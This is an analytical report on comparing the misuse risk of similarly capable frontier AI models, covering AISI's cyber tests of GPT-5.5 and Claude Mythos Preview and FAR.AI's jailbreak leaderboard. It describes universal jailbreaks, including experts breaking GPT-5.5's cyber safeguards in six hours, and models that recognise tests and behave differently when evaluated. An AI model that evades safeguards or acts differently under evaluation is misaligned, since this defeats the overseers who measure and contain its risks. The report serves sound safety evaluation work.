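# Comparing the risks of similarly capable frontier AI models from different developers

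## What it means for two similar models to carry different risk

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few other companies build them, and rival companies' newest models often score close together on capability tests. Some of these tests measure dangerous capability, which is what a model can do in a harmful field, such as cyberattack or weapons biology, when its safeguards are off and testers try to get its best performance. Two models from different developers might take over the same simulated company network equally often in such a test and still not be equally dangerous.

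Two models with similar test scores do not necessarily carry the same risk. One developer may sell its model to anyone with a payment card while the other admits only vetted security firms. One may also have trained its model to refuse attackers far more reliably. The test scores don't measure these differences. The model's risk profile is what matters to the public, meaning the kinds of severe harm the model could contribute to once it is in use, and how likely and how large each is. That profile depends on the safeguards (trained refusals, filters on inputs and outputs, account monitoring and bans) and on the deployment policy, meaning the developer's rules on who may use the model, in which version, and with which safeguards on.

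Companies' own safety rules start from capability. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, covers twelve companies' policies. Nine set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Murray, Quarks and colleagues object that nobody measures the risk itself under such rules, so nobody can tell how much the safeguards have reduced it. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, developers do decide after a model crosses a threshold whether the risk that remains with safeguards in place is acceptable. But the Forum concedes that risk estimates for AI are still more qualitative than those in fields such as nuclear engineering.

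### From capability to harm

In a misuse scenario, where a person uses the model to do damage, several links connect a test score to actual harm. Some number of people would try the attack in a given year. A share of them get access to the model, and a share of those get past its safeguards unnoticed. The model's help then raises their chance of success by some amount, which is its uplift. Each success does some amount of harm. Multiplying the links gives

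expected extra harm = would-be attackers × share with access × share past the safeguards × uplift × harm per success.

Researchers divide the chain differently. Murray and colleagues separate the number of attackers from the number of attempts each one makes per year. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) multiply yearly attempts, chance of success and harm per success for each type of attack. They do this once with AI and once without, then add up the differences. They scale the result by an exposure factor for how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access to a hosted model, which users reach only through servers its developer or a partner controls. It is less for restricted access and can be more for an open-weight model, whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download, run and alter.

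In an example with invented numbers, a thousand people want to carry out a cyberattack. Two models are equally capable because either would raise an attacker's chance of success by 2 percentage points. Model A is open to everyone, and 20% of the attackers get past its safeguards. Model B's developer admits only 1% of the attackers, but 80% of those admitted get past its safeguards.

| Invented example | Model A | Model B |
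|---|---|---|
| Would-be attackers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share who get access | 100% | 1% |
| Share of those who get past the safeguards | 20% | 80% |
| Attackers who receive the model's help | 200 | 8 |
| Uplift | 2 points | 2 points |
| Expected extra successes | 4 | 0.16 |

Model B has much worse safeguards than Model A but, by this estimate, only a twenty-fifth of the risk, almost entirely because of its access rule. If Model A's safeguards were strengthened and nothing else changed, the two models would carry equal risk when 0.8% of attackers got past Model A's safeguards. At 0.5%, Model A would yield 0.1 extra successes against Model B's 0.16, making Model A safer even though it is open to everyone.

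If both models attract the same attackers, who do equal damage with each success, then the number of attackers and the harm per success don't affect which model ranks as riskier. This helps because both quantities are hard to estimate. When Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts how AI would change one type of attack, the experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, varied much more than their estimates of probabilities. But if the few who slip through Model B's vetting are professionals who do 25 times as much damage per success, Model B loses its advantage. AI can also change the number of attackers. Across nine attack scenarios, Murray and colleagues estimated that AI adds to risk through more attackers, more attempts, a higher chance of success and greater damage, with no one factor dominant. They advise against basing decisions on their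 exact figures.

The safer of two models may still not be safe enough. Anterola and colleagues calculate that if a model can complete a whole network intrusion on its own at least some of the time, its exposure would have to be limited to about 1.5% of the public-access level to keep expected harm under a benchmark of $1 billion. Model B, at 4% of Model A's exposure, would exceed that limit. The inputs are their own illustrative guesses, so the 1.5% is only an example of the kind of target an auditor could check.

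Treating safeguards as a gate that people either pass or fail is a simplification too. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, treat them as a cost in time. Testers try to evade the safeguards, and the developer records how many harmful requests they get through for the hours they put in. Suppose a novice with an unprotected model would make *r* requests at a rate of *Q* per day, and so reach a certain chance of success after *r/Q* days. With the protected model the same novice gets there only after *r/Q + E(r)* days, where *E(r)* is the time lost to evasion, and some people give up before then. Expected yearly harm is

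R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* the damage per success, *p(t)* the chance of success after time *t*, and *f(t)* the distribution of the time people are willing to invest. The difference between *R* with the protected model and *R* with no model at all is the harm the model adds. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion to the work of Murray and colleagues, uses a similar starting point: attackers who make little or no use of AI.

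Testers worry so much about universal jailbreaks because they can sharply reduce the time an attacker needs. A universal jailbreak is one reusable method that gets a model to answer most harmful requests in a field. Once somebody publishes one, that time, *E(r)*, falls towards zero for everyone who reads it, and the model's place in a comparison can change within days even though its capability stays the same. In one simulation by Clymer and colleagues, risk took three months to exceed the developer's limit after such a jailbreak appeared, which would leave time to fix the vulnerability or restrict access. They call the risk model behind the simulation a toy with highly uncertain parameters. It also covers only novices with less than $30,000 to spend, whose projects take weeks. The developer would not have that time to respond to an attack that needs just a few answers.

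A model's absolute risk is all the expected harm its use contributes to, even if another tool could have been used instead. Its marginal risk is the expected harm it adds beyond a stated baseline, such as internet search or a rival's model already on sale.

A model can also cause harm without a malicious user, by taking an unsanctioned action, which is a harmful or forbidden step that no user asked for. This risk depends on how often people use the model with tools and permissions that could do damage, how often it takes such a step, whether anyone stops it in time, and how bad the result is. The number of would-be attackers doesn't affect it. Vetting customers does little to help, and could make things worse if the vetted customers are the ones who give the model the widest permissions. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) likewise classes loss of control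 as a malfunction, separate from malicious use.

Risk can also come from theft of a model's weights. It depends on how likely an intruder is to copy them, what the thief does next and whether the copy spreads. The developer's access rules, filters and account bans don't apply to a stolen copy, and the thief can retrain it to stop refusing requests. If a stolen Model B reached all 1,000 attackers in the invented example, the expected extra successes would rise from 0.16 to 20, five times the figure for Model A. Eleven of the twelve policies that METR compared include measures to protect the weights.

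### What "similar capability" can mean

People who call two models equally capable often have an overall index in mind. One example is the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, set an ECI record of 174, above the previous high of 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, and it and Fable 5.2 are now at the top of the ECI (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index has the same two leaders, with Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 59 (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

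A gap of a few points may or may not be meaningful. Epoch recently changed its statistical method and can now estimate the probability that one model is more capable than another (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). The method gives a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, and a 99% probability that Astra is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, an earlier Anthropic model. These probabilities don't measure the size of the lead, so even a near-certain lead can be small. Tim H (2026) criticizes the method in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, claiming that its treatment of perfect scores affects the results.

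Models with similar overall scores can also have opposite strengths. In an earlier edition of the ECI, whose scores are not comparable with those above, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks these scores down by subject. Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167. The software engineering scores are probably more relevant to the risk of cyberattacks, though a direct test of attack skills would be better still.

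Even cyberattack involves more than one skill. Anterola and colleagues distinguish finding and exploiting software weaknesses from carrying out an intrusion from start to finish, and they note that skill at finding weaknesses and skill at exploiting them improve at different speeds. A claim that two models have similar capability therefore needs to specify the field and task before it can support a claim about risk. A tie on an overall index is at most a reason to investigate further.

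### How testing can create or hide a gap

Elicitation is the effort testers make, through tools, prompts, computing budget and retries, to bring out the most a model can do. Unequal effort can make equally capable models look far apart. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) gives two results for the same model on ARC-AGI-3, a puzzle benchmark. The benchmark's operator got 62.7% with its standard harness, the software that connects a model to a test, and 99.9% with an alternative one. A rival that scored 80% would look well ahead of Astra or well behind it, depending on which figure a reader had seen.

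User-selected settings have a similar but smaller effect. Fable 5.2 leads the Artificial Analysis index at its maximum effort setting. One setting lower, the top models tie at 62, according to the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

How well a model performs in cyberattack tests depends heavily on its budget of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Anterola and colleagues report gains of up to 59% when testers raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off. A model that never finishes the attack within the tester's budget may therefore finish it within the larger budget that a well-funded criminal could use. Chance also affects the results, because each run is expensive and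 testers do few of them. Two complete successes in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. Anterola and colleagues therefore recommend that testers fix the budget, the harness and the number of runs in advance.

Two models' scores may also come from different versions of a test. Scores on CyberGym, a benchmark that asks models to reproduce real software vulnerabilities, vary widely between versions. On the full set of 1,507 tasks, the best success rate that Anterola and colleagues list is about 20%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 81.8% on a subset that the company ran with its own harness. An easy test creates the opposite problem, because a strong model and a much stronger one get nearly the same score. Top models solve about 93% of Cybench, an older set of hacking exercises.

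Commercial comparisons often mix several of these differences. OpenAI presented GPT-6.2 Astra as ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, but it ran the two models at different effort settings, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Astra's score covered all 122 tasks and Fable's only 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine tasks that used a fallback model. These differences don't make OpenAI's claim false, but the comparison would be a poor basis for calling one model more dangerous.

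A fair comparison of risk needs to measure both capability and safeguards, because a model that refuses a task can earn the same zero as a model that fails at it. If testers switch off one model's safeguards and leave the other's on, the difference in their scores may come entirely from refusals. If both models have safeguards on and score near zero, one may be unable to do the task while the other only refuses, and a jailbreak would reveal the difference. Clymer and colleagues measure the two separately. They test capability on a version of the model trained to answer everything, and safeguards on a version protected as it would be in use.

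Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often than they used to, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. If only one of two models behaves differently under test, even careful elicitation may make the two look equally risky when they are not.

### Where the evidence comes from

Developers know the most about their models' risks because they can test a model with its safeguards off, and they know whom they have turned away and how many accounts they have banned. They publish part of this in a system card, a report on a model's tests and safeguards that comes out with the model. But they choose which tests to run and what to publish, and many rely on internal tests that, as Anterola and colleagues complain, outsiders cannot easily verify. Unflattering disclosures probably deserve more trust than flattering ones. OpenAI's system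 card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi quotes at length in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that resistance to jailbreaks declined and that the model showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising tests as tests.

Government testers, chiefly AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), can run the same test on rival developers' models, which makes them a natural source of like-for-like comparisons of capability. For example, AISI has results from its network attack exercise for several generations of OpenAI and Anthropic models, although no independent group has yet replicated them. Testers cannot learn from such an exercise who a developer's real customers are or how well the developer screens them.

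Independent testers, such as academics and non-profit groups, usually work with the product that the public gets, so they measure capability and safeguards together. They can test more when a model's weights are open. Bogaart and colleagues describe an experiment in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, studied security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users and built working attacks from them. In an offline test environment, it compromised six recent versions for about $1,000 each. Outsiders can do little such testing on a restricted model. Anterola and colleagues list what an auditor would need from the developer instead: how often identity checks admit the wrong person, how often misuse slips past monitoring, how often criminals take over legitimate accounts, and how secure the weights are. Model A and Model B differed on these measures in the invented example.

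Incidents are the only direct evidence of harm in the world, but the record of them is incomplete. Much of what Bengio and colleagues cite on AI in real cyberattacks comes from AI companies' own security analyses, so a developer that looks harder will find more. A popular model will turn up in more incidents than an obscure one even if each user is equally risky, and use of a downloaded copy leaves no record on the developer's servers. Ordinary cybercrime gives some idea of how much goes unreported. The FBI's complaint centre recorded $16.6 billion in losses for 2024, while the estimate that Anterola and colleagues use puts the worldwide cost at around $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The larger figure also includes spending on defence, but reported losses are clearly a lower bound. Catastrophes are rare, so a year or two without one is weak evidence that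 one model is safer than another.

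## GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview: equal cyber scores, different release policies

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations, for defensive security work. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the general public a little over two weeks later. AISI ran the same cyberattack tests on both models, and their scores were very close. This is one of the closest real cases to the hypothetical Model A and Model B, but the scores are weaker evidence of equal capability than the headlines suggested.

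### The tests and the scores

AISI uses two kinds of cyber test. One is the capture-the-flag task, in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve hidden text, the flag. AISI has 95 such tasks at four levels of difficulty. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the advanced tasks include reverse engineering, attacks on cryptography and writing exploits for memory flaws. At the top level, Expert, GPT-5.5 had an average success rate of 71.4% (±8.0 points) and Mythos Preview 68.6% (±8.7 points). The older GPT-5.4 scored 52.4%.

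The other kind of test is a cyber range, a simulated network that the model attacks from start to finish. The Last Ones, a 32-step range from the AI Security Institute (AISI), has about 20 machines in four subnets. The model starts without any passwords and has to find weaknesses, steal login details, move from machine to machine and reach a protected database. AISI estimates that the whole attack would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 later finished in 2 of 10.

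AISI then received a newer version of Mythos Preview and published its results in May in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* This version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and was the first model to finish Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system.

| AISI result | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Expert tasks, average success | 71.4% ± 8.0 | 68.6% ± 8.7 |
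| The Last Ones, first results | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones, May post | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 (newer checkpoint) |
| Cooling Tower, May post | not solved | 3 of 10 (newer checkpoint) |

### What ten runs can show

Ten attempts are far too few to tell a model that scores 2 from one that scores 3. Suppose the two models are identical and each finishes the range 25% of the time. The chance that a model finishes exactly *k* times in ten is

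P(k) = C(10, k) × 0.25^k × 0.75^(10−k),

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to pick which *k* of the ten runs succeed. Squaring P(k) and adding up the results for every *k* from 0 to 10 gives the chance that both models get the same count, which is about 21%. So two identical models would get different counts roughly four times in five.

With 10 runs per model, only a very large gap in success rates would be statistically significant. If one model succeeds in 2 runs, the other must succeed in at least 8 for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level under Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two small sets of successes and failures. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 20% and 30%, a tester would need about 290 runs of each model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per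 million output tokens. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens per run, so at list price a full-length run would cost a paying customer at least $2,500, and 290 of them would cost at least $725,000.

The May results are also inconclusive, though they look more decisive. If the newer Mythos checkpoint and GPT-5.5 were equally good and had nine successes between them, a gap of three or more would occur about 37% of the time. The newer checkpoint did better on both The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, so it is more likely than not that it was ahead, but these results don't establish that.

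GPT-5.5's reported count has also changed. OpenAI's system card gives AISI's pre-release result as 1 of 10, so three publications give three different figures for GPT-5.5 on the same range. AISI's May post doesn't explain the rise from 2 to 3. The average number of steps completed is more informative than a count of full successes, because a run that fails at step 30 counts for more than one that fails at step 5. On that measure, GPT-5.5 and the first version of Mythos Preview were also about level, averaging around 22 of 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best Anthropic model at the time, averaged 16.

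### What the margins on the Expert tier mean

A margin of ±8 could be a 95% interval, which would contain the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the test, or a single standard error, which gives a range only about half as wide. AISI's earlier figures for GPT-5.5, in OpenAI's system card, help to settle which it is. GPT-5.5 solved 90.5% ± 12.9 of the Expert tasks at least once in five attempts. That percentage fits 19 tasks out of 21, and with 21 tasks the standard error is

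√(0.905 × 0.095 / 20) ≈ 0.066, or 6.6 points.

Multiplying by 1.96, the usual factor for a 95% interval, gives 12.9, so the system card's ± is a 95% interval. The card also lists GPT-5.5's average success rate across single attempts as 66.7% ± 15.9, which implies a standard error of 8.1 points. The later margin of ±8.0 for the same model at the same level is therefore very probably one standard error.

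On that reading, the 95% intervals run from about 56% to 87% for GPT-5.5 and from 52% to 86% for Mythos Preview. Intervals can overlap even when a difference is real, so it is better to look at the difference directly. GPT-5.5 leads by 2.8 points, with a standard error of √(8.0² + 8.7²), or 11.8 points, if the two errors are independent. The 95% interval for the difference then runs from GPT-5.5 being 20 points worse to 26 points better. Even if AISI's margins were already 95% intervals, the range would run from 9 points worse to 15 better.

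These figures don't justify ranking the two models or calling them equal. Showing that they are equal would require an interval narrow enough to rule out any gap that matters, and this one is so wide that it doesn't clearly separate GPT-5.5 from GPT-5.4, which scored 19 points lower. A task-by-task comparison would be more precise, since both models faced the same tasks and differences in task difficulty would cancel out, but it can't be done from the averages alone.

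The gap in results was very small. AISI ran each of the 21 Expert tasks five times, for 105 attempts per model, and the averages are consistent with 75 successes for GPT-5.5 and 72 for Mythos Preview. In April, AISI had scored Mythos Preview at 73%, which would have put it ahead.

AISI's longest tasks can't separate the models because both score close to perfect. Six tasks in the set AISI uses to track progress would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time with a limit of only 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 solved five every time within that limit, and the sixth every time once AISI removed it.

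### What the tests left out

The networks in AISI's ranges had no active defenders and none of the defensive software that many companies run, and AISI did not penalize models for setting off security alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once given access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. It reached much the same conclusion about GPT-5.5. AISI tested GPT-5.5's capabilities using a version that refused fewer requests, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's caution that ordinary users may not have access to the same capabilities.

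Tests by the security company Irregular and by OpenAI give some evidence of how GPT-5.5 performs against defences. Irregular found that it succeeded in 98% of attempts at simulated network attacks but only 54% of attempts at evading detection. In one of OpenAI's cyber ranges, the model had to learn a network's detection rules and get around them, and setting off too many defences at once locked it out for a time. GPT-5.5 passed and two earlier OpenAI models did not, but a pass required only one success in 16 tries.

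A more important gap concerns zero-days, software flaws that the maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. Anthropic's system card says Mythos Preview can find and exploit zero-days in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, and the company gave this as its reason for limiting access. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on widely used, well-protected software, including browsers, with large amounts of computing power. Over several days the model found credible flaws and in some cases took partial control of a program, but it never produced a complete working attack. Based on this result, OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High on its cyber scale, below Critical.

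The companies chose their own targets, tools and budgets, so their reports don't prove that Mythos Preview was better at this. But AISI built its ranges around common weaknesses, such as unpatched software, bad configuration and reused passwords, so two models could score equally on those ranges and still differ in the skill that worried Anthropic most.

### How each company controlled access

Anthropic's programme for Mythos Preview, Project Glasswing, began with eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and the security company CrowdStrike. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Partners could use the model only for defensive security. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, plus $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

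Anthropic argued that the skills that help defenders find flaws would also speed up attacks if the model were widely available. The company wanted to give the defenders of important software a head start. Its safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require it to restrict access, so knowing which thresholds the model had crossed would not have been enough to predict who would get access.

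OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT and to software developers with what OpenAI (2026) called its "strongest set of safeguards to date". The company trained the model to refuse clearly harmful requests, such as help with stealing credentials or deploying malware. On cases from real use that were chosen to be difficult, GPT-5.5 followed OpenAI's cyber policy 92.8% of the time, compared with 96.4% for GPT-5.4. The two models scored about the same on artificial cases. In addition to this training, a fast classifier picks out conversations about cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model then examines the responses and blocks any it rates as high risk.

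OpenAI can also restrict or ban an account that shows signs of malicious use. OpenAI says businesses that build products on its models can label their individual users, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole business.

Security professionals often need help that these safeguards would block. OpenAI's answer is Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that loosens the safeguards for people and organisations whose identity it has checked. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access:

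- Ordinary users get GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards.
- Vetted defenders get GPT-5.5 with fewer refusals, for work such as analysing malware, finding vulnerabilities and checking that a fix works.
- A smaller group, responsible for critical infrastructure, can preview GPT-5.5-Cyber, which also helps with authorised attacks on the user's own systems.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less than GPT-5.5, not to be much more capable, and paired it with stronger identity checks and closer monitoring. A person familiar with the model put its abilities roughly on par with Mythos, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). Under trusted access, OpenAI still blocks work such as credential theft and attacks on other people's systems. From June 2026, it also required individuals with access to its most permissive models to use phishing-resistant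 account security, because a criminal who takes over a vetted account gets that account's permissions.

OpenAI said it aimed to slow attackers down while helping as many defenders as possible, "without requiring OpenAI to centrally decide who is allowed to defend themselves". Neowin contrasted Anthropic's select few partners with the thousands of developers who were getting access to OpenAI's security-focused models.

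### The jailbreak of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards

General release depends heavily on safeguards, which AISI also tested. In six hours of work, its experts developed a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.5 to produce forbidden content for every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. The jailbreak also worked when the model was carrying out longer tasks with tools.

OpenAI then made several changes to its safeguards, but AISI could not verify the final setup because the version OpenAI provided contained a configuration error. OpenAI also hired outside testers and reports that the final launch version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak they had found and confirmed. This is useful evidence that the safeguards block known methods, but much weaker evidence about whether a new team could find another method in a similar amount of time.

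Six hours is not much time for a criminal group with the right skills. But AISI's experts knew the field well, unlike most would-be attackers. A real attacker would also have to avoid a ban while experimenting, and might have to start again after OpenAI changed its safeguards. The public record is therefore enough to conclude that the tested safeguards failed against experts, but not to estimate how many attackers could get through the final version.

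The finding also doesn't show that Anthropic's safeguards were stronger, because Mythos Preview's exposure was low only because few customers had access to it. The jailbreak result would help compare the two companies' safeguards only if the same experts had spent similar effort trying to jailbreak both models.

### Fewer attackers or more defenders

Harm from misuse is only one side of the comparison, because defenders can use the same model to prevent attacks. What matters in the end is

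net change in harm = harm added by misuse − harm prevented by defenders.

Anthropic's restriction on access to Claude Mythos Preview reduces both the harm and the benefit the model can bring. OpenAI's general release of GPT-5.5 increases both, and its safeguards are meant to reduce the harm without losing too much of the benefit. Neither company has published the figures needed to calculate the net effect.

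The strongest argument for restriction concerns zero-days, which are previously unknown software flaws. In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi predicted chaos if anyone with a credit card could use the model, because attackers could exploit such flaws in nearly all the world's software. Giving access to a few defenders can still help many people, since everyone who installs an update benefits when Apple or the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw, even if they never use Mythos Preview. Anthropic says the model had already found thousands of zero-days when the company announced the programme.

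Defenders outside the programme still have a reasonable complaint. Apple cannot fix a hospital's reused passwords or a town council's badly configured server, and AISI's ranges contain those kinds of weakness. Updates also don't protect organisations that are slow to install them, and a published fix can show attackers where the flaw was, as GLM 5.3 demonstrated with Firefox. But after testing Mythos Preview, AISI recommended installing updates promptly, good access controls, careful configuration and thorough logging, none of which requires a frontier model. Smaller organisations lose something by waiting for access, but they can do much of the most valuable security work without it.

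OpenAI's case for general release is that there are many defenders and any one company knows little about them. A list of several dozen partners will miss competent people who protect systems the developer has never heard of. Checking users' identity and purpose can reach many more of these defenders, while safeguards still apply to everyone else. But attackers can use whatever the safeguards fail to block. An attacker with a working jailbreak needs only one unpatched flaw, while a defender has to find a flaw, fix it and get the fix installed. General release is therefore easier to justify if safeguards hold for months than if experts can break each new version in an afternoon.

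### How long a restriction lasts

Anthropic had expected other companies to need six to eighteen months to release a model with similar cyber skills, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). By the end of April, AISI had published GPT-5.5's results. The Decoder suggested that Anthropic could have skipped its extra caution, and mentioned critics who suspect that a shortage of computing power was the real reason for the slow rollout. The public evidence doesn't establish Anthropic's motives, but the company's argument about attackers can be right even if it was also short of computing power.

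A rival's release weakens the case for restriction only to the extent that attackers can use the rival's model. If GPT-5.5's safeguards held perfectly, attackers would gain little from it, and an unrestricted Mythos Preview with weak safeguards would add a great deal of risk. If GPT-5.5's safeguards were easy to break, attackers would already have a similar tool, and Mythos Preview would add less. The marginal risk of releasing one company's model therefore depends on another company's safeguards and on whether the two models have the same dangerous skills. The AISI scores don't establish whether they do for zero-days.

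*OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026) cites an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model did just as well when its user gave it more help. If that holds generally, skilled attackers gain less from either flagship than the headlines suggest, and a leak would mainly benefit people who couldn't provide that help themselves.

Open-weight models limit how long restricting a hosted model can keep its cyber capabilities out of public hands. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* records a July 2026 finding that recent open-weight models matched the cyber performance of hosted models released four to seven months earlier. If the same gap applied to Mythos Preview, a downloadable equivalent would arrive between August and November 2026. A few months of restriction can still be worthwhile if defenders use them to fix flaws. The benefit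 depends on how many fixes reach users in that time, rather than how many flaws are found.

### Leaks and vetted users

Unauthorized users also got past Anthropic's access restrictions. Tech Brew (2026) reports that a group that met on the chat platform Discord gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, before the US government's cyber-defence agency had it. According to Fortune (2026), one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's location from details that hackers had taken from another company. The group had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that its own systems were affected.

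Restricting access still limits who can use a model, despite one leak to a seemingly harmless group. The group needed an insider and had to know where to look, and most criminals have neither advantage. But the leak shows that the number of approved organisations is a poor measure of how many people can reach a model, since each organisation has its own employees and suppliers. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that Anthropic later invited about 150 more organisations. The expansion helps more defenders but also gives an intruder more ways in.

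OpenAI's vetted programme has the same weakness on a larger scale. A dishonest applicant can pass an identity check, and an honest one can later misuse the access or lose control of the account. Unlike a customer list alone, the blocks that still apply to vetted users limit the damage. But these blocks are looser than the public safeguards, and loosest for the small group with GPT-5.5-Cyber.

The companies' policies have since moved closer together. OpenAI says it first released its next models, the GPT-5.6 series, to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request, and planned a broader release afterwards. Anthropic kept the later Mythos models limited to vetted organisations, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. In the spring, the White House had reportedly urged Anthropic not to give more organisations access to Mythos Preview, so by then developers were no longer deciding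 alone who could use their frontier models.

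## Four flagship models under the same jailbreak tests

In July 2026, the non-profit research group FAR.AI published *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), which ran the same jailbreak tests on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 from SpaceXAI (better known as xAI). The study reports hundreds of universal jailbreaks on Grok and Gemini and none on Claude or GPT-5.6 Sol.

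This is strong evidence that Grok and Gemini lacked defences their rivals already had, but much weaker evidence that Fable 5 and Sol are secure. The gap between the two pairs did not extend to every field.

### The requests and the attacks

The study covers five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattack. FAR.AI used a language model to draft 360 harmful requests, 72 for each field. Half are for specific technical information with little legitimate use, and don't state a purpose. The other half are less technical and make the harmful intent obvious. Two outside experts rated each of the technical requests on whether it was realistic, how harmful the answer would be, and whether someone could reword it to sound innocent. They agreed less often on chemistry and explosives, where many materials and procedures also have legitimate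 uses.

Without a jailbreak, all four models refused almost every request. FAR.AI sent each request ten times and counted the model as complying if even one answer was harmful. Grok 4.5 complied with 15 of the 360 requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol with one each, and Claude Fable 5 with none. A buyer running this test would have seen little difference between the last three.

FAR.AI collected 67 building blocks for attacks, mostly adapted from public sources, and wrote software that can combine them in more than 100 million ways. It drew 1,000 of these combinations at random. An experienced red-teamer, someone who attacks systems to find their weaknesses, built another 500 from blocks that tend to work, without tailoring them to any one model or field.

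An attack counts as a universal jailbreak if it gets harmful answers to at least 75% of the requests in at least one field. Trying every attack on every request would have cost too much, so FAR.AI tested in three rounds. An attack had to work on at least 4 of 8 requests in a field, then on at least half of 24 others, and finally on 75% of all 72. An attack that works 75% of the time would pass the first round about 97% of the time, so that short round eliminates few good attacks.

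### How FAR.AI graded the answers

Three automated graders, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, scored each answer from 0 to 1 on how fully it complied, whether it addressed the attacker's actual goal, and how much of a prepared list of harmful details it contained. A jailbreak counted as successful if the answer scored at least 0.75 on each of the first two measures and 0.5 on the third. Checking only for refusals would have been misleading, because OpenAI trains its models to answer some dangerous questions with safe information instead of refusing, as The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant* explains.

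Five members of FAR.AI's red team then labelled 600 answers by hand. A second person labelled a fifth of them, and the two sets of labels agreed well (kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The automated graders wrongly flagged 2.3% of the answers that humans judged not to be jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of the answers that humans judged to be jailbreaks. The team calculated these rates after rechecking the 84 answers on which humans and graders had disagreed. Rechecking only disagreements can raise the measured agreement but never lower it, though here it rose only from 86% to 89%.

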